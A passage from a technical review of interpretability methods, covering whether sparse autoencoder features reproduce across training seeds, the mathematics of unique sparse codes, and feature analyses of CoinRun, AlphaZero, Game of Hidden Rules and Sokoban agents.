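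Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs from new seeds. On average, about 35% of the features in one SAE appeared in none of the other eight. If each run drew its features at random from a larger pool of true ones, and every feature had a 42% chance of appearing in any other run, the share missing from all eight would be 0.58⁸, or about 1%. Random draws therefore don't explain the result, and some features must come back nearly every time and others almost never. The most frequently active features tended to be repeatable and the rarest tended not to be, although a significant number of unrepeatable features were active often.

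A feature that doesn't reappear when the SAE is retrained can still be easy to describe. One such feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 on an automated test. The feature matched with it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer, often non-English words. On average, though, features that appeared in more training runs had better descriptions.

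Overlap fell as SAEs got larger or had more features active at a time, and rose with longer training. SAEs trained with the λ penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs did. Earlier studies had found more than 90% of features shared between seeds on GPT-2, but their SAEs were smaller and trained with a penalty.

### Higher agreement in other studies

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Position*. They report a consistency of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language-model activations and argue that researchers should measure consistency routinely. Their score, like the direction match in SynthSAEBench, is the average similarity of matched pairs.

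An average similarity of 0.80 conflicts less with a 30% overlap than it seems to. For example, if three-quarters of the pairs had a similarity of 0.97 and the rest had 0.30, the average would be 0.80, but a quarter of the features would have no real counterpart.

The two studies disagree about which type of SAE is more stable. Song and colleagues created artificial activations from 16 known features in 8 dimensions, with three active at a time. TopK matched the true directions with an average similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for the standard SAE. They had configured TopK with the true number of features and the number active at a time, which nobody knows for a real model.

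A larger test suggests that the ranking depends on how many features share the same number of dimensions. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) placed between 3,072 and 12,288 known features in 768 dimensions. With 3,072 features, TopK and the standard SAE both reached 0.98. With 9,216, the standard SAE fell to 0.78 and TopK to 0.23. TopK's success in a small test is therefore weak evidence about an SAE with 131,000 features.

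In 2025, Thomas Fel and others raised agreement in a different way with the Archetypal SAE, in which each direction must be a weighted average of real activations. According to Nelson and colleagues, this made the dictionaries more stable. Song and colleagues warn that such constraints may limit what an SAE can represent. Constraints also make agreement weaker evidence, because they leave fewer possible answers whether or not the right one is among them. For example, SAEs given the same fixed directions would agree perfectly without learning any of them.

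*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 138 studies and found that their differing assumptions, goals and experimental settings make it hard to draw conclusions about how well SAEs work.

### When a sparse code is unique

Mathematicians studied this problem long before SAEs existed. The easier version takes the dictionary D as known and asks whether an input has only one sparse code, meaning one list of feature strengths with at most k of them nonzero. Suppose two such codes, z and z′, produce the same input. Then

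D(z − z′) = 0

and z − z′ has at most 2k nonzero entries. If every set of 2k directions in D is linearly independent, this is possible only when z = z′. This is called the spark condition.

Random directions easily satisfy the condition for a unique code. In 768 dimensions, any 768 of them are almost certainly linearly independent, so a code with up to 384 active features would be unique. But this holds only if the reconstruction is exact, because two independent directions can be nearly parallel, and then a tiny error is enough to mistake one for the other.

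David Donoho and Michael Elad gave a stricter condition in 2003. Let μ be the dictionary's coherence, the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two of its directions. A code is then the sparsest possible one if its number of active features satisfies:

k < ½(1 + 1/μ)

With μ = 0.1, the guarantee covers up to five active features, but SAEs often use dozens. Among 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, the most similar pair would have a similarity of about 0.19, which lowers the limit to three.

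Coherence considers only the worst pair. The restricted isometry property, which Emmanuel Candès, Justin Romberg and Terence Tao used in 2005, considers whole groups of directions:

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

This must hold for every sufficiently sparse z. It means that D roughly preserves the lengths of sparse codes, with δ as the allowed distortion. If it holds for codes with 2k active features, two k-sparse codes that each reconstruct an input to within an error of ε must be close to each other:

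‖z − z′‖ ≤ 2ε / √(1 − δ)

For a pair of directions, δ is their absolute cosine similarity. Codes that use only those two directions can differ by about 3.2ε when δ is 0.6 and by 20ε when δ is 0.99. Nobody can check the property directly for a large dictionary because it has far too many groups of 2k directions.

### When the dictionary is unique

An SAE has to learn the dictionary as well. Christopher Hillar and Friedrich Sommer proved that sparsity can make the dictionary unique too, even if it has more directions than dimensions. In the version that Song and colleagues give, the data must include a suitable set of

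k · C(m, k)²

inputs, where m is the number of features and C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k of them. Any two dictionaries that satisfy the spark condition and reconstruct all these inputs exactly, with at most k features each, must then be the same up to order and scale.

Song and colleagues argue that this explains why TopK SAEs can be consistent. TopK enforces the limit of k features, and training reduces the error. They also prove that the spark condition holds if the encoder recovers every sparse code from its own reconstruction.

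The theorem shows that agreement is possible, but real SAEs do not meet its conditions. Their reconstructions are not exact. A TopK SAE that Nelson and colleagues trained had an average squared error of 0.166 on Pythia activations scaled to length 1. The theorem also requires an unattainable number of inputs, more than 10¹⁹⁰ for 4,096 features with 40 active. For the small test with 16 features and three active, it requires 940,800. Song and colleagues came close to the true dictionary in that test with only 50,000, so the requirement is much stricter than necessary in easy cases.

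### One dictionary, two codes

Nelson and colleagues ask for more than a repeatable dictionary. Let D and D′ be the dictionaries from two independent training runs on unlimited data, and let f and f′ be the encoders. They call an SAE nearly identifiable if some reordering of the features, with sign changes allowed, makes both the dictionaries and the codes nearly equal. With Π for the reordering:

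‖D − D′Πᵀ‖ ≤ ε_D, and ‖f(x) − Πf′(x)‖ ≤ ε_z for almost every input x

The definition requires only that the runs agree, not that they find the true features. Nelson and colleagues consider such agreement a bare minimum. The definition also sets no limit on the two errors, so in practice identifiability is a matter of degree.

Agreement on the codes does not follow from agreement on the dictionary. Take four directions in a plane: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1), d₃ = (2, 1)/√5 and d₄ = (1, 2)/√5. The activation (3, 3) then has two exact codes:

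3d₁ + 3d₂ = √5 d₃ + √5 d₄ = (3, 3)

Each decomposition uses two features, and they have none in common. Two SAEs could both learn these four directions perfectly and still decompose the same input into completely different features.

Nelson and colleagues prove that such dictionaries exist for any k of at least 2. The dictionary in their proof is very artificial, because all its directions lie in just k dimensions. The theorem therefore shows that researchers have to check the codes separately, but not that real dictionaries are often this ambiguous.

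### The approximate isometry condition

Nelson and colleagues require isometry only for groups of features that occur in the data, so that they can measure whether the condition holds. They take the features active on either of two inputs and require D to roughly preserve the length of any code built from these features alone. They prove that if two SAEs satisfy this condition and reconstruct their inputs well, and the inputs combine features in sufficiently varied ways, the SAEs' dictionaries and codes must nearly match. The remaining differences shrink to zero as the reconstruction error does.

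After the paper was accepted, the researchers wrote a version of the proof for the proof checker Lean, with help from GPT-6 Astra, and found that one assumption about the variety of the data was too weak. The theorem holds with a stronger assumption. They do not claim that an SAE meeting the condition has found the true features, or that its stability extends to other kinds of data.

They also turned the condition into a training penalty. For a group of directions D_S, the penalty measures how far the eigenvalues of D_SᵀD_S are from 1. For two perpendicular directions, both eigenvalues are 1, so the penalty is zero. For two directions with a similarity of 0.6, the eigenvalues are 1.6 and 0.4, so the average squared distance from 1 is 0.36.

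Their "identifiable SAE" (iSAE) combines this penalty with AbsTopK's signed codes. A second version, iSAE-ME, also replaces the one-step encoder with a five-step one. They trained each version from several seeds, with 4,096 features. In the table, "directions" is the average similarity of matched directions. "Active" is the number of features active in both SAEs divided by the number active in either, the same formula as the agreement score for spike sorters.

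| Version | Artificial data: directions | Artificial data: active | Pythia: directions | Pythia: active | DINOv2: directions | DINOv2: active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| AbsTopK | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| iSAE | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| iSAE-ME | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.36 |

iSAE-ME was almost perfectly repeatable on artificial activations with random directions, but it was the least repeatable of the four on real activations by these measures.

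Each SAE had 40 active features per input, so a score of 0.40 on Pythia means that two TopK SAEs agreed on about 23 of them. AbsTopK raised this to about 31, and adding the isometry penalty lowered it to about 28, although the penalty did help on DINOv2. The gain on Pythia therefore came from the signed codes, not from the theorem's condition.

On these real activations, neither version of Nelson and colleagues' model had both the lower reconstruction error and the better stability that they describe. iSAE was more stable than TopK but reconstructed slightly worse. iSAE-ME reconstructed best, but its directions and active features were less consistent across retrained runs.

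In a further test, Nelson and colleagues kept each learned dictionary but computed the codes with matching pursuit, which picks features one after another, instead of the SAE's own encoder. On Pythia, the penalty now raised agreement about active features from 0.40 to 0.47. The penalty had apparently made the dictionary less ambiguous, but the SAE's encoder did not produce codes that reflected this.

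### What a one-step encoder misses

A one-step encoder scores each feature separately, so it cannot consider whether another feature already explains part of the input. Suppose a dictionary contains d₁ = (1, 0, 0), d₂ = (0, 1, 0) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.6, 0.53), and the activation is d₁ + d₂ = (1, 1, 0). An encoder that scores each feature by its dot product with the activation gives scores of 1, 1 and 1.2. If it keeps the top two, it keeps d₃, which is absent, and drops either d₁ or d₂, although both are present.

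Training could find encoder weights that cancel these overlaps for three features in three dimensions, but no set of weights can cancel them all for 4,096 features in 768 dimensions. Sparse coding instead compares combinations of features, and would select d₁ and d₂ because together they leave no error. A multi-step encoder moves towards this solution by using active features to lower the scores of others.

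Choi and colleagues measured how much accuracy the shortcut lost on their artificial activations. They kept the trained dictionaries and replaced the encoder's codes with codes optimised for each input. With 3,072 features, the correlation between recovered and true strengths rose from 0.83 to 0.98 for the standard SAE and from 0.86 to 0.95 for TopK. With 12,288 features, TopK had learned the wrong dictionary, and its correlation stayed at 0.02 even with the optimised codes.

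They concluded that the encoder also harms the dictionary, since poor codes during training lead to poor updates. Their method, ConSDL, has no encoder. For each input, it does the following:

1. Find the non-negative code that minimises the squared error plus the λ penalty, given the current dictionary.
2. Keep the features this selects, but recalculate their strengths without the penalty, which makes them too small.
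3. Update the dictionary to reduce the remaining error, with an extra penalty if very similar directions are active together.

ConSDL recovered the true features almost perfectly in all 16 artificial settings, including those where the SAEs failed. On activations from two image models and two language models, matched directions from different seeds had an average similarity of 0.84, and the strengths of matched features had a correlation of 0.78.

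Choi and colleagues report these results as improvements of 17.6% and 35.9% over the average of six types of SAE. Over the best type on each measure, the improvements were 1.9% and 13.3%. Most of the advantage over the best SAEs is therefore in the codes, where the encoder would be expected to do the most damage. In the probing tests, ConSDL's features were about as useful as those of the strongest SAEs, and better in only a few cases. ConSDL also takes more compute to train, and the four models are small.

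Their tests also exposed a weakness in the consistency score: a dictionary can score higher by repeating the directions that are easiest to find. Without the penalty on similar directions, the dictionary for the image model CLIP scored 0.85 between seeds, but 5,564 of its 12,288 directions were near-copies of others. With the penalty, only one duplicate remained and the score fell to 0.78.

### Evidence from disagreement and agreement

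If two SAEs of the same size share only 30% of their features, they cannot both have found the one complete list of true features. Such a list could still exist, since one run could be more correct than the other, or the shared features could be true and the rest artifacts. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the SAE's loss, which has many local optima where training can stop.

The theory of Peng and colleagues, in which small SAEs find the most common true features first, supports a version of the last possibility. It fits the finding that frequent features are the most repeatable. It also allows a larger SAE to find more true features even as the percentage of shared features falls. It doesn't easily explain the features that are often active but appear in only one run.

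Agreement between seeds is some evidence that a method has found the true features. Across the artificial settings of Choi and colleagues, this agreement correlated at 0.90 with recovery of the true directions and at 0.99 with recovery of the true strengths. Researchers without ground truth can reasonably distrust a method whose runs disagree.

But retraining cannot reveal an error that the training objective rewards. The objective rewards both feature hedging and feature absorption, so every successful run could produce the same mixtures, or the same features with the same gaps.

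Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested for such gaps in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They gave a language model examples of text that activated a feature, had it write similar text, and checked whether the feature was active there too. Of 1,347 features with very good interpretability scores from a million-feature SAE on Gemma-2-2B, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts. Poorly matched texts don't explain these misses, since human judges rated 79% of the missed texts indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% for genuine examples. Sensitivity, the share of new texts on which a feature was active, was lower on average in wider SAEs. Two runs could agree perfectly on a feature with such gaps.

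Runs can also agree because they started from the same random seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, was trained from the same seed. Other researchers had matched features between layers using that collection, and Paulo and Belrose think the matching probably depended on the shared seed.

Luke Marks and others trained two SAEs together to make their features align. This may produce better features, but when researchers train for agreement, it is no longer independent evidence that the features are real. Similarly, the refractory-period check is no longer independent once a spike sorter has used it.

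### Changes in research priorities

Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE as a useful way to divide up activations, not as a list of the features a model truly uses. Song and colleagues want to keep aiming for a repeatable list and to improve the methods for producing one.

Two of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from trying to decompose networks completely. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solution would directly help make advanced AI safe. Anthropic's team described a similar change a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). It had long aimed to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable parts, but now favours work that is likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to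 18 months.

Lindsey's reasons are largely practical. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so researchers need to monitor activations directly, and they also need to investigate why models have misbehaved. Lindsey also acknowledges that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult. The change is a judgment about which research will be useful soonest, so it is weak evidence about whether any particular SAE feature is real. Anthropic has also kept working on SAEs, and its *Circuits Updates* (2026) included a new variant, the turn-averaged SAE, in June.

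As an alternative to SAEs, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). This method has no dictionary of features to match between seeds. But training rewards reconstruction, as it does in an SAE, and does not directly reward faithful descriptions, so the team checked its findings with other methods. Two such systems trained from different seeds could still describe the same activation differently, and researchers would then need a way to compare sentences instead of directions.

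## NMF in game-playing agents: CoinRun and AlphaZero

Most of the tests on artificial networks so far used language models or artificial activations. With a game-playing agent, researchers can also compare a feature with the state of the game and with what the agent does next. In the best-known example, from 2020, Jacob Hilton and others applied NMF to an agent trained on CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels. The player runs from left to right, dodges enemies and buzzsaws, and collects a coin at the end of the level.

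### How the CoinRun features got their labels

The agent sees one small image at a time and has no memory. Its network outputs a probability for each of nine actions and a value that estimates the chance of reaching the coin. Hilton and colleagues studied the third of five convolutional layers, which scan the image for local patterns. This layer has 32 channels, each recording how strongly one pattern appears at each position in the image.

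The researchers recorded a few thousand images from the agent's games and built a matrix with one row for each position in each image and one column for each channel. Each factor is therefore a weighted combination of channels, found without information about where in the image a row came from. To label a factor, they looked at the image patches where it was strongest.

Some of the 16 labels were simple, such as "coin". Others covered two things, such as "agent or enemy moving right", and a few appeared more than once. When the researchers examined the coin factor position by position, they found it also responded to a white square in the top left corner, where the game displays the agent's speed. A label based only on the strongest patches can miss a second meaning like this.

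They got more useful factors by applying NMF to attributions, which measure how much each activation contributes to the value. If A is the list of activations in the layer and F computes the value from them, then:

attribution = A ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αA) dα

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The integral averages the slope of F as the activations grow from zero to their actual size. Suppose the value rises one-for-one with an activation until the activation reaches 1, then stays flat. At an activation of 2 the slope is zero, but the average slope from 0 to 2 is 0.5, so the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the full rise.

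NMF requires non-negative inputs, but attributions can be negative, so Hilton and colleagues split each row into its positive and negative parts. For example, (3, −2) became (3, 0) and (0, 2). Most of the resulting factors consisted almost entirely of a single channel. NMF had mainly picked out the channels that mattered, so it is unclear how much it added beyond ranking the 32 channels by attribution.

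### Blinding the agent to buzzsaws

To test two of the labels, they edited the network so that later layers could no longer read the factor's direction v. They multiplied the next layer's weights by:

P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖²

This removes the part of every activation that lies along v. Each agent then played 10,000 levels, and the researchers recorded what it hit when it failed.

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
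|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

This is strong evidence that the agent uses both features. Each edit also serves as a control for the other. If removing any direction made the agent play worse in general, the enemy edit would have caused more buzzsaw failures. The enemy edit was slightly less precise, because failures from enemies moving right also rose eightfold. Enemies can turn around, so the agent may have failed to notice some while they were moving left and hit them after they turned.

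The last row of the table shows that the buzzsaw feature is only part of how the agent detects buzzsaws. Making the buzzsaws invisible raised buzzsaw failures by 31.83 percentage points, while the edit raised them by 12.39, or 39% as much. Repeating the edit with further directions increased this share to about 50% at most before the agent's other abilities suffered.

### The diversity hypothesis

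Hilton and colleagues proposed that interpretable features tend to arise if, and only if, the training data are diverse enough at the relevant level of abstraction. CoinRun randomises the layout of objects, and the layer that detects objects had the clearest features. To test the idea, they varied the number of game levels used in training, choosing seven values and training two agents at each. Two researchers independently rated eight features of each agent.

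| Training levels | New levels completed | Features rated interpretable (average) | Lowest and highest of the four ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% | 4% and 53% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% | 6% and 23% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% | 10% and 21% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% | 24% and 45% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% | 54% and 90% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% | 75% and 90% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% | 70% and 96% |

The trend is much larger than the disagreement between the raters, but they still disagreed widely. For one of the agents trained on 100 levels, one rater called 53% of the features interpretable and the other 9%.

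The researchers also note that the raters could partly guess the number of levels, because the value rises smoothly when an agent has memorised how long a level lasts. The raters stopped rating once the trend seemed clear, which may have exaggerated it. The researchers call the results illustrative and the hypothesis highly unproven.

The ratings are also an imperfect test of whether a feature is real, because raters marked a feature down if it gave weight to background objects. An agent that has memorised 100 levels may use the background to tell how far it has got, and a feature that correctly described this would have received a low rating.

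### Moving the coin

In ordinary CoinRun, the coin is always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. Hilton and colleagues point out that this makes attributions ambiguous. Suppose the value should rise by 2% when the end of the level comes into view. The network could add 1% for the coin and 1% for the wall, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. Any split that adds up to 2% fits the training levels equally well, including one that gives the coin 0%.

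In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 CoinRun levels with the coin at the end, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still dodged obstacles well, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports the same result.

It is harder to say whether the coin had any influence. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tested a similar agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a simple program that moved right and jumped at random. The difference is too large to be chance, but the trained agent was better at avoiding hazards, so it had more opportunities to run into the coin. Langosco and colleagues used a better baseline, an agent that behaves as if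 the coin were invisible. Their trained agent reached the end without the coin less often than this baseline, which suggests the coin had some effect on its actions.

They also examined the critic, the part of the network that estimates the value. Across 950 images, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time, although the critic's estimate was highest just before it. The critic had learned to assign high value to the wall, while the actor, which chooses the moves, had learned to go right. An explanation of an agent's value estimate can therefore be wrong about its actions, and Hilton and colleagues based their main analysis on the value estimate.

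These agents used a different network and played a later version of the game, so the results do not show how Hilton's agent would behave if the coin moved. They do, however, show that a label such as "coin" establishes little, since the image patches that most strongly activate a coin detector could also be the ones that most strongly activate an end-of-level detector. Even if a feature detected coins perfectly, that would not show that the agent is trying to get them.

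The editing test could not have settled this on ordinary levels. An agent that just runs right will reach the coin even without seeing it, so removing its coin feature might cause no failures. Researchers would have to show the network coins without walls and walls without coins, then remove the feature on levels where the coin has moved.

A little variety in coin placement during training greatly reduces the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that agents pursued the coin much more reliably when 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, placing coins anywhere in the last 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins in any position. These results resemble the diversity hypothesis, but both studies measured behaviour, not whether the features became easier to interpret.

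### AlphaZero's 720 factors

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) applied NMF to each of the 20 blocks of layers in AlphaZero's network. Each block has 256 channels for each of the 64 squares, so 10,000 chess positions gave a matrix of 640,000 rows and 256 columns. They extracted 36 factors per block and showed each factor's strength on a chessboard.

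A few factors had a clear meaning. One factor in the first block marked diagonal moves of up to three squares. This fits the network's design, because each layer combines only neighbouring squares, so longer moves take several layers to work out. A factor in the third block appeared to count how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square. Another seemed to mark good moves for the player, such as capturing an undefended queen.

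The researchers checked these descriptions by eye on 50 randomly chosen positions and found that they held in most cases. They say an interpretation is definitive only after a quantitative test, ideally one that changes the input. The third-block factor would have been easy to test, since a short program can count the attackers of every square in thousands of positions. Researchers could also add an attacking piece and check whether the factor rises on the squares it attacks.

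Most factors in the later blocks remained unexplained. McGrath and colleagues suggest that they may have chosen the wrong number of factors, that a factor's activity on a square may not relate to that square, or that some factors are too complex to understand without tracing them back to earlier layers.

The same study tested human chess concepts much more thoroughly than the NMF factors. The researchers trained classifiers and regressions to read concepts such as king safety from the activations, evaluated them on held-out positions, and repeated the analysis on a second training run, with very similar results. This shows that the human concepts can be read consistently from the activations, but it doesn't show the same for the NMF factors.

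### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people might not know yet. They did not use NMF. AlphaZero searches through possible continuations before it moves, so they compared the line it preferred with lines it considered worse. For each concept, they looked for a direction v that solves:

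minimise ‖v‖₁, with v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations after t moves of the better and the worse line. (Taken literally, v = 0 is a solution, so in practice the condition must include some margin.)

They first validated the method on concepts with human labels. In one layer, the condition held on 99% of held-out data for the presence of particular pieces, 92% for strategic themes, and only 76% for concepts from the chess program Stockfish. Adding a theme's direction to the activations also helped AlphaZero solve puzzles on that theme, and directions that did better on held-out data helped more. The NMF factors were not tested with this kind of intervention.

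The researchers' main test of each new concept was whether AlphaZero could teach it to an earlier version of itself. They chose a version that rarely made the same moves as AlphaZero on positions typical of the concept. This student trained on some of those positions, and the researchers tested it on others. For comparison, a second student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This test removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

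The first student learned the concept positions faster, but it also improved more than the second on random positions. The concept positions may therefore have been better training material in general, in which case part of their advantage would not depend on any specific concept.

Finally, four grandmasters tried puzzles based on the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions and then tried new puzzles. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, 33% to 58%, 25% to 42% and 38% to 44%. Each score appears to be based on only 12 or 16 puzzles, so the fourth player's gain was probably a single puzzle. Together, the four players solved about 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 52 afterward.

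The study had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied other AlphaZero games. The players may have learned a specific concept or just become better at guessing AlphaZero's style, especially since answers were scored by whether they matched AlphaZero's move. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that puzzle difficulty varied and describe one concept that a player apparently failed to learn. The result is encouraging, but it is stronger evidence that experts can learn from AlphaZero's play than that each direction is a separate concept.

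### Copying policies and guessing hidden rules

*Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Concept-Based Policy Distillation* (Bekkemoen and Langseth, 2025) presents a concept-based form of policy distillation, which trains a simpler model to copy an agent's decisions. An accurate copy shows that the concepts carry enough information to predict the agent's actions, but not that the agent uses them. On ordinary CoinRun levels, a copy that heads for the coin could match an agent that just runs right, and the two would behave differently only if the coin were placed elsewhere.

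Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also applied SAEs to a small game agent in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained a transformer on the Game of Hidden Rules, in which a player sorts objects into four buckets. One of two hidden rules determines which bucket each shape belongs in. Squares, for example, belong in bucket 2 under the first rule and bucket 0 under the second. The only feedback the agent gets is whether the game accepts each move. It often tried one rule first and switched to the other after a rejection.

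The researchers trained an SAE on the agent's activations and looked for features that matched the shape or bucket the agent chose. For each concept, they selected every feature with a precision of at least 0.8, then counted the group as active if any feature in it was active.

| Concepts | Recall of the group | Precision of the group |
|---|---|---|
| Shapes | 0.785 | 0.722 |
| Buckets | 1.000 | 0.513 |

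The perfect recall for buckets is weak evidence on its own, because a group of features that was always active would also have perfect recall, with an average precision of 0.25 across the four buckets. A group can also be much less precise than the features in it. Suppose four features are all active on the same 80 correct decisions, and each is also active on 20 wrong ones that the others are not. Each feature has a precision of 0.8, but the group is active on 160 decisions, so its precision is only 0.5.

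The SAE's training objective also weakens the test. It added a term to the usual loss that rewarded features for predicting the agent's action scores:

α‖G(z) − ℓ‖²

Here z is the list of feature strengths, ℓ the agent's action scores, G a linear prediction of those scores and α the weight of the term. The SAE had learned to predict actions, so the match between its features and the chosen bucket is unsurprising. An SAE trained without this term would provide more independent evidence.

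Some individual features were more informative. One was active at the start of episodes when the agent put circles in bucket 1, a move that succeeded about half the time, as expected for a first guess between two rules. But Tan and colleagues did not change any features. They could test whether the agent uses such a feature to keep track of the rule by holding it at its earlier value after a rejection and seeing whether the agent fails to switch.

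### Rank, restarts and held-out levels

Neither NMF study reports how its factors change with the rank, which is the number of factors fitted. In the experiment with fluorescent beads, fitting too many components produced copies of the same patterns. The repeated labels in CoinRun, such as two factors for the left end of a platform, could also be copies, or they could be detectors for platforms that look different. Refitting with 8, 12 and 24 factors would show whether the pairs merge, which would help distinguish the two explanations.

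To choose the rank, an analyst can fit the factors on some levels and test them on images from others. The test hides some channels in the new images, estimates the factor strengths from the rest and predicts the hidden values. If the analyst instead estimates the strengths from all the channels, reconstruction error cannot be used to choose the rank. With 32 factors for 32 channels, each factor could be a single channel, and the error would be zero on any image. Single-channel factors would fail the hidden-channel test, because they contain no information about the other channels.

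NMF can reach different solutions from different starting points, and neither study compared several runs. The risk is probably lower for CoinRun, where most factors had a channel that contributed to almost no other factor, which is one of the conditions that help make a factorisation unique. Repeated runs matter more for AlphaZero, especially for the unexplained factors in later blocks. If those factors change from run to run, they may be artefacts of the starting point.

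The labels should also be tested on held-out data. The CoinRun edits partly did this by measuring failures on 10,000 levels instead of on the images used to assign the labels, but the researchers tested only two labels this way. They could have used the game's record of where every coin, enemy and buzzsaw was to calculate precision and recall for all the object labels on new levels. They did find two false positives by searching for sudden changes in the value. The network had mistaken a yellow-brown shape beside a wall for a coin, and the agent's own body for a buzzsaw. This kind of search finds only errors that change the value, so it gives no error rate for the features themselves.

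## A Sokoban agent whose plan can be read without demixing

In CoinRun, NMF applied to attributions mostly picked out single channels, so the demixing may have added little. Researchers tested this more directly on a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban.

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable, and most levels require planning. The agent uses DRC(3,3), a network design that Arthur Guez and others introduced in 2019. Its three layers each run three times before every move and carry a memory from one move to the next. Each layer has 32 channels, each holding one number for every square of the board. The network learned from rewards alone, without a program that searches through moves. It still solved more levels when it had extra time before its first move, which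 suggested that it was planning.

### Earlier work with probes and SAEs

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained linear probes on the network's memory at each square. One probe predicted the direction in which a box would next leave that square, and another did the same for the player. The box probe had an F1 score of 0.86 and could predict most pushes 50 steps ahead. The player probe scored 0.72. Thomas Bush and others found a similar plan in concurrent work published in 2025.

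To test whether the network uses this plan, the 2024 study changed the memory just enough to raise a probe's output to a chosen value α:

h′ = h + (p / ‖p‖²) · max(0, α − p·h)

Here h is the memory at a square and p is the probe's list of weights. The edit changed the move as intended in 49.3% of cases for boxes but only 7.1% for the player. Some edits may have failed because the new push would have trapped the box, so the researchers also tried all three alternative directions and counted a case as a success if any of them worked. This raised the success rates to 82.5% for boxes and 20.7% for the player.

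However, three attempts would raise the scores anyway. If the attempts were independent, success rates of 49.3% and 7.1% would become 87% and 20%. The higher scores are therefore poor evidence that traps explain the failures.

The same study trained TopK SAEs on each layer, with 16 to 64 times as many features as channels. Every interpretable feature the researchers found was already in a single channel. The SAE features for the player's next move had F1 scores 5.9% lower, on average, than the matching channels, even though there were far more SAE features to choose from. But the features they list concern the next move and the targets, so this comparison doesn't show how well an SAE could find the long-term plan.

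### 59 path channels

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then inspected all 96 channels by hand and sorted them into groups.

| Group | Channels | What the channels mark |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Squares from which a box will move in one direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | Squares from which the player will move in one direction |
| Combined path | 29 | Future moves in two or more directions |
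| Next action | 8 | The player's next move |
| Entity | 8 | Mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the player |
| No label | 21 | No clear pattern |

They call the first three groups path channels. Short-term path channels predict moves up to about ten steps ahead, and long-term ones predict later moves. If two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel marks the second push well in advance. The short-term channel for that push becomes active only after the first box has passed.

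The plan can be read without demixing from 30 channels with one direction each, but the 29 combined channels, nearly half of the path channels, are mixtures. One of them is positive for pushes to the left and negative for pushes to the right, much like the single unit that held f₁ − f₂ in the smallest example of superposition.

### A control for the number of channels

To check the groups, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the memory in selected channels. At each step, they set a channel's stored value to zero and recomputed it from the previous observation alone, so the channel could still respond to the current board but could no longer carry a plan from move to move.

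Erasing the memory of the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing more channels would probably do more damage even if the labels meant nothing, so the researchers also erased a random 37 of the path channels. That cut the solve rate by 41.3%, about four times as much as erasing the 37 non-path channels. In CoinRun, the two edits served as controls for each other, but nobody had matched them for size.

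This control rules out the number of channels as the explanation, but not the amount of memory in each. Taufeeque and colleagues describe the non-path channels as mainly short-term, so erasing their memory should do little harm whatever the path channels contain. The test identifies the channels whose memory the network depends on, but only other tests can show that this memory is a plan.

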